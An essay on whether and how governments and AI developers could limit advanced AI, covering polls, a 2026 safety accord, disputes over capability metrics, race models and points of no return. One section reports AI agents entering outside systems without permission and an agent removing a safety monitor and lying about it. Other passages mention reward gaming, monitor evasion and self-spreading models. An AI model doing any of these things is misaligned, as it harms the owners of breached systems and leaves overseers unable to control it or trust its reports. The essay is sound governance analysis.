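The pause on recombinant DNA research and the ban on blinding lasers were anticipatory, as is the resistance to geoengineering. The rules on challenge trials were mostly reactive, because they grew out of public anger at earlier medical experiments. The Washington Naval Treaty was a reaction to a ruinous war and a new arms race, though it also aimed to prevent another war. The superpowers had not fought a large biological war when the Biological Weapons Convention was agreed, but Japan had used plague and other diseases to kill many Chinese civilians decades earlier.

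Two of the clearest anticipatory limits required little sacrifice, since scientists only had to delay DNA experiments briefly and governments only had to give up a laser weapon of doubtful value. When the Hague ban on bombing from the air began to look like a military disadvantage, the major powers let it lapse. Geoengineering may be an exception to this pattern, but the worst of the warming it would reduce has not arrived, and governments may be less willing to hold back when it does.

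The Montreal Protocol comes closest to being a demanding, preventive limit that lasted. Governments signed it before anyone had proved that CFCs were destroying ozone, even though opponents warned of heavy costs and the loss of many thousands of jobs. But the largest CFC producer already expected to earn more from the substitutes, and the United States expected to gain even if it acted alone.

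## Limits on advanced AI: the public, the developers and the states

DuPont could support a limit on CFCs because it expected to sell their replacements at a higher price. Companies that build advanced AI have no such replacement to sell, because a limit would take away the more capable model itself. The public would mostly lose future benefits, such as medicines that might have arrived sooner. Governments would give up a possible military and economic advantage, and would have to let rivals check that they had done so.

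### What people say about slowing AI

The Associated Press and the research centre NORC surveyed 2,140 American adults in late September 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reports that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly under half said the same about competing with China.

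A week earlier, CBS News asked 2,051 adults what American AI companies should do. Only 12% wanted them to stop development, while 43% wanted them to slow it down, 37% to keep the current pace and 7% to speed up. Most also thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). American companies can slow down and still stay ahead only if China slows down too or the United States already has a large enough lead, and few Americans think it has a lead. In June, 36% said China was ahead in AI and 12% said the United States was, according to Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026).

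Poll results on AI depend on whether pollsters make people choose. Gallup found in 2025 that 79% of Americans thought it important for their country to have more advanced AI than others. But that December, when voters had to choose between careful development and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China, eight in ten chose care, according to Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*. Small changes in wording also matter. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that 77% told Quinnipiac University in September that companies should stop or slow down, 22 points more than in a CBS poll. Quinnipiac's question added "until their safety can be evaluated", which makes the limit sound temporary and reasonable.

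Outside the United States, support for a pause is similar but often falls short of a majority. A September poll for Politico asked people in six countries whether to pause AI development to reduce risks or continue it for significant benefits. Support for pausing ranged from 45% in Germany to 51% in Britain, and between 30% and 40% in each country wanted to continue, according to Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*.

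One question in the same poll came close to testing whether people would hold back if others didn't. In Canada and Britain, 53% of respondents said they would let their country fall behind in AI for the sake of safety. Nearly half of Americans who voted for Donald Trump in 2024 said their country must not fall behind, even if staying ahead meant taking risks. Canadians and Britons may find falling behind easier to accept because their countries are not leading in AI.

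People in many other countries feel better about AI. Gallup surveyed adults in 37 countries and found more positive than negative feelings in 34 of them (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). This doesn't contradict the other polls, because a person can like AI and still want limits on it, but it is a reason not to generalize from six Western countries to the world. It also matters who would run a global limit. An earlier international survey, *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025), found that more people trusted their own country and the European Union to regulate AI than trusted the United States or China, the two countries whose agreement a limit would need most.

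### Why these polls say little about sacrifice

None of these questions mentioned anything the respondent might lose. Someone who wants AI companies to slow down is approving a limit on somebody else, much as a person without a car can approve of a congestion charge. Support for climate treaties fell when Bechtel and Scheve stated the cost per household. Pollsters could run a comparable test for AI by telling respondents that a slowdown would delay new cancer drugs by two years, or reduce the value of their pension fund, before asking whether they support it.

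People could lose little if a limit applied only to new models, because they would keep the chatbots they already used and miss only improvements they had never tried. Such a limit should cause less control aversion than a rule about room temperature, because no inspector would need to enter anyone's home.

That may change as people come to rely on AI. In December 2025, 48% of American voters used it at least monthly, six points more than in June. Neil Chilson of the US-based Abundance Institute told Politico that most people had heard frightening stories about AI but had not yet felt its benefits, and that experiencing them would eventually offset the fear. If Chilson is right, public support for a limit could be at its highest now. That would reverse the pattern in Stockholm, where support rose after the limit began.

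### Whether the 2026 incidents changed opinion or law

AI agents are models that carry out tasks on their own, such as writing and running code. During 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed that their agents had entered outside computer systems. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. In October OpenAI said that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor from some code and lied about it, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026).

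It is hard to tell whether these incidents changed public opinion. In a Fox News poll in January 2026, 59% of voters said AI was moving too quickly. In October, 71% told The Economist and YouGov that it was advancing too quickly. But the two pollsters asked different questions, and Americans had been growing more worried before the incidents. The share who were extremely or very worried about AI rose seven points in the two years to December 2025, and in May 2026 nearly eight in ten voters already considered federal regulation urgent, according to Balara (2026). The incidents also came shortly before the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly called for a slower pace, so those calls could have moved opinion instead. Brookings' *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* had already noted that too few surveys repeat the same questions over time.

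In September California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an order speeding up new standards for AI oversight and told state agencies to study whether the most advanced models should be required to have an off switch. President Trump called the warnings about AI a hoax. On 29 September he and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord.

Under the accord, each company that trains frontier models (the most capable ones) should monitor them, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor and give a committee of its board oversight of all three. The incidents probably influenced the text, since the signatories also committed to ensuring that models do not hack or access systems in unintended ways.

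The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", has no legal force and no penalties, according to Outlook India's *Trump Says AI Deal Is ‘Morally Binding’, Urges Tech Giants To ‘Self-Police’*. The companies had already taken or promised some of its measures, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. It also sets no limit on how capable a model may be, so the incidents led to more checking but not to a cap. Like Birkland's focusing events, they changed what people were arguing about more than they changed the law.

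### What the developers propose for one another

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before crossing each one. They argued that people might lose control of a system far beyond their understanding, even if it shared their aims.

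The developers described their position as something like Sen's assurance problem. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI had stopped training and testing its strongest models while it worked on safety and security. OpenAI said this came at a "real competitive cost", and it didn't know whether its rivals kept to comparable standards. Common standards would let a company be careful without falling behind. Anthropic had also acted alone, and Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* reports that it delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks.

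These pauses are better evidence than the statements, because the companies gave something up to make them. But the pauses were short, and each company chose its own. Press reports linked OpenAI's pause to a series of security incidents, so the company may have needed the time anyway. No one yet knows whether either company would obey a years-long limit imposed by an outsider just as the company was about to overtake a rival.

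On the day OpenAI proposed its limits, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for Congress to pass a law requiring risk assessments, independent tests and oversight of advanced AI. OpenAI did not specify who would enforce its limits or what governments would do, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

### The dispute over what to measure

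A limit needs a number that outsiders can check, as navies could check battleships. OpenAI suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, along with other tests. Eight days earlier, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published the company's figures, in which lower numbers mean better predictions. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began solving open problems in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further large changes between 0.70 and 0.68. Pachocki wanted developers to agree on a level they would not cross until they had better ways to understand and monitor AI.

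On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, replied that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable. Developers first train a model to predict text, and perplexity measures the result. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and the training rewards success. This can make it far more capable without improving its predictions. These are some of the figures Kaplan used, as reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*:

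| OpenAI model | Prediction loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the most capable of the four. Kaplan also warned that developers could game the measure, and that a limit on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which can teach models to earn rewards in ways nobody intended. The Washington Naval Treaty similarly led navies to build more cruisers by limiting battleships.

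Kaplan preferred to combine tests of finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, records of how much AI speeds up AI research, and outside auditors working inside the companies. Developers would also wait before using a new model internally to build its successor. These checks cover more of the danger, but auditors would have to use more judgement, and companies could dispute the results.

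Pachocki had acknowledged most of the weaknesses, including the difficulty of comparing companies that test their models on different text. OpenAI measured its models on its own private code, so outsiders cannot verify its figures. The two companies therefore seem to agree on the idea of a shared limit but not on how to tell if a rival has broken it. Without a way to tell, a company gets little assurance from a rival's promise.

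Antitrust law is a further obstacle. In the United States, competitors who agree to hold back their products can be breaking the law, and a good motive is a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had banned competitive bidding, although the society argued that price competition would endanger the public. Developers probably face less legal risk in agreeing on how to test models than in agreeing on how capable a model may be. The White House accord provides for regular meetings on safety standards, but it has no legal force and so can't exempt anyone from antitrust law. Congress could pass an act that grants an exemption or imposes the limit directly, in which case companies would be obeying the government rather than an agreement among themselves.

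### When two states would both choose to pause

A national limit would not bind foreign rivals. Critics of a moratorium often say that each state does better by racing whatever the other does, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that whether this is true depends on how bad it would be to lose control of superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds people at almost every economically useful task.

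In their model, two states each decide once whether to race or to pause. A state that wins safely gets 1. If the winner takes all, the loser gets 0. If the winner raced, there is a 15% chance that people lose control of the AI, in which case both states lose an amount C. A pause removes this risk but slows the state down.

Suppose the states are equally capable. If they make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning. On one of the paper's settings, a state that races while the other pauses wins about 82% of the time. It will prefer racing against a pausing rival if

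0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C) > 0.5,

which is true when C is below about 1.6. These are the average payoffs to one state for three values of C:

| This state | Its rival | C = 1 | C = 3 | C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses | Pauses | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Races | Pauses | 0.57 | 0.33 | −0.53 |
| Pauses | Races | 0.06 | −0.19 | −1.04 |
| Races | Races | 0.28 | −0.03 | −1.08 |

When C is 1, each state does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both paused. When C is 3, each wants to pause if the other pauses and race if the other races, so each needs assurance that the other will pause. When C is 10, each prefers to pause even if the other races, but only slightly.

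States are more willing to pause when winning matters less or when nobody is sure what it takes to build superintelligence. Doubling that uncertainty in the model lowers the value of C at which a joint pause can hold, from 1.6 to about 0.8. Barrett found that uncertainty undermines cooperation, but in Barrett's games people didn't know where the danger began, which made each sacrifice seem less likely to matter. In this model, the states are unsure whether they can win, which makes racing less tempting.

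### How much depends on the assumptions

If losing control could mean that everyone dies, a value of 10 for C seems low, so the model makes restraint look easy. Much then depends on whether governments accept the 15% risk estimate. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance. A government that put the risk at 1%, and expected the same speed advantage from racing, would pause alongside a pausing rival only if losing control were about 38 times as bad as a safe win is good.

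The model also conveniently assumes that when both states pause, one of them still wins in the end, without any risk. A real moratorium might end without anyone having made superintelligence safe, or might never end. States also decide only once in the model, so neither can pause and then speed up after seeing the other cheat. Roussel and colleagues expect that adding more countries would make a pause harder to sustain. Two of the researchers have ties to the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be built safely.

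An older model, in *Racing to the Precipice* by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, has a more pessimistic result. Competing teams choose how much care to take, and each is tempted to take less in order to win. According to Roussel and colleagues, the harm from a disaster in that model can't exceed the benefit of winning. With equal states and the settings used above, that assumption alone would rule out a joint pause, because C could never reach 1.6. The newer model's more hopeful result therefore comes largely from allowing a disaster to be worse than losing the race.

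Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that teams can become more reckless when they know how far their rivals have got, so publishing measures of progress could increase the danger. Pachocki accepted that OpenAI's figures would give competitors a clearer picture of its position. Inspectors could instead report only whether each side has kept to the limit, which would provide assurance but reveal less about who is ahead.

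### The case that rivalry with China defeats restraint

President Trump said in September that "whoever wins AI, wins". The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, argued in 2025 that a ban would give China an enormous advantage. It noted that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba had announced a plan for superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment, soon after Western scientists called for a prohibition.

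This case can be stronger in the model by Roussel and colleagues than its critics usually make it. Suppose C is 3, and that one state would win 80% of the time if both raced or both paused. By racing while the stronger state pauses, the weaker state raises its chance of winning from 20% to about 53%. That is just enough to make racing worthwhile despite the risk of disaster. The stronger state still prefers to pause, so it may be overtaken. If the Chinese or American government thinks it is behind, it has this reason to exploit the other side's caution.

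The difficulty of verification makes an agreement between states even harder to reach. A government can hide a training run in a military data centre more easily than a battleship in a harbour, and it may refuse to let inspectors into the centre even if it is complying. An American president who signed an agreement on AI would have to trust that China was not secretly breaking it, as the Soviet Union broke the Biological Weapons Convention. If that trust was mistaken, and the first country to build superintelligence gained a lasting advantage, the president could not undo the mistake.

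This is a strong argument against a long unilateral pause, but a weaker one against an agreement that both sides can check. China would have the same reason to fear losing control, since an uncontrolled system built anywhere would threaten it. The argument also assumes that the winner can control the system it builds. If it can't, building the system before China does is no protection.

Leaders' perceptions of the payoffs may matter more than the payoffs themselves. Roussel and colleagues cite summits, new safety institutes and public statements since 2023 as signs that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI. But a president who calls warnings about this a hoax in effect sets C, or the chance of incurring it, close to zero. Racing is then rational in the model whatever China does.

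### What a limit would forgo

A limit would also delay any benefits of the models it forbids. Many Americans who want AI to slow down also expect it to lead to medical and scientific breakthroughs. If developers had agreed not to go below 0.80 on OpenAI's scale, they would have stopped before building the model at 0.76, which began to solve open problems in mathematics. A limit on general capability can't easily block dangerous abilities without also blocking useful discoveries, because the same model may provide both.

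Suppose that more capable AI would save a million lives a year but might also kill all 8 billion people. A limit that delays it by one year would save more lives on average than it loses if it lowers the probability of that catastrophe by more than one in 8,000. Supporters of a limit find this persuasive because the required reduction is so small. Opponents can reply that a delay might not lower the risk at all, and could raise it by letting less careful developers catch up. They can also point to nuclear power, where restrictions lasted for decades and people burned more coal instead. Perhaps nobody will press for a limit's repeal, because the patients who die waiting for a cure will never know that the limit delayed it.

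### How long governments could wait

Applying the timing condition to AI requires identifying a point of no return. One such point is when governments could no longer restrain development even if they all wanted to. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists 15 ways this could happen and rates how far each could be reversed.

Barnett starts from a particular kind of limit. Governments would ban training runs above a set amount of computing, gather most AI chips into data centres they can monitor, and check one another's compliance. They would also restrict research that lets developers do more with fewer chips. People could go on using existing models. The 15 developments would each make such a system harder or impossible to run:

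| Rating | Developments |
|---|---|
| Reversible | Developers defeat the monitoring of chips; AI companies gain political influence; states refuse inspections; states fail to deter violations |
| Difficult to reverse | Governments lose track of existing chips; they lose track of new chips; developers train models across many small sites; restrictions on research fail; society comes to depend on AI; power spreads among more countries or war breaks out |
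| Almost impossible to reverse | Training methods keep improving; new methods need far less computing for training; someone develops a catastrophically dangerous model; someone releases one; someone releases models that can survive and spread on their own |

The last row includes merely developing a dangerous model because nobody can prove that every copy is gone. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few are enough to run it, and the largest open models fit into about a terabyte of storage. If a copy escaped, inspectors would have to watch small groups of chips everywhere.

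Better training methods can make limits on AI unenforceable without any dramatic event. According to estimates Barnett cites, the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Suppose that training a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips today and that inspectors can find any site with more than 100. After a 1,000-fold improvement, developers could train the model on 100 chips and avoid detection. That would take a little over six years at the slowest rate and about 20 months at the fastest.

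If governments need three years after accepting a limit to build the inspection system, they could wait a little over three years before accepting it at the slowest rate, but at the fastest they would already be too late. If they prepared now and cut the delay to six months, they would have about 14 months to decide even at the fastest rate. Barnett recommends preparations such as tracking chips, keeping chip manufacturing in few places, developing ways to monitor chips and opening talks between the United States and China. Britain's government prepared in a similar way when it planned rationing three years before the war.

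Kaplan's figures give some support to the worry about computing limits. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, so a ban on training runs above that level would not have applied to them.

Some conditions still favour a limit. A few factories make nearly all advanced AI chips, and most of the chips are in large data centres that are hard to hide. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep distrust, which Barnett takes as a precedent. However, AI inspectors would also have to account for copied models, a problem that missile inspectors did not face.

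Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours a halt to advanced AI development, and parts of the argument are open to dispute. The ratings are one researcher's judgements rather than measurements. Barnett also counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if someone could modify it to help build a harmful one, a definition so broad that people could disagree about whether such a model already exists. The preparations may also have greater drawbacks than Barnett suggests. Keeping chips in a few large data centres would give a handful of cloud companies and governments more control over AI, and regularly interviewing researchers about their work would intrude heavily on science.

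Barnett admits that nobody knows where the points of no return are, and concludes that governments should act early. Early action makes sense if it has few drawbacks and the danger is real, but the same reasoning could justify limits on almost any poorly understood technology. It is more convincing for a register of chips, which governments could abandon if the danger turned out to be small, than for restrictions on research, which would hold back discoveries from the first day. If governments put off both, only a much harsher limit may work by the time they agree on the danger.
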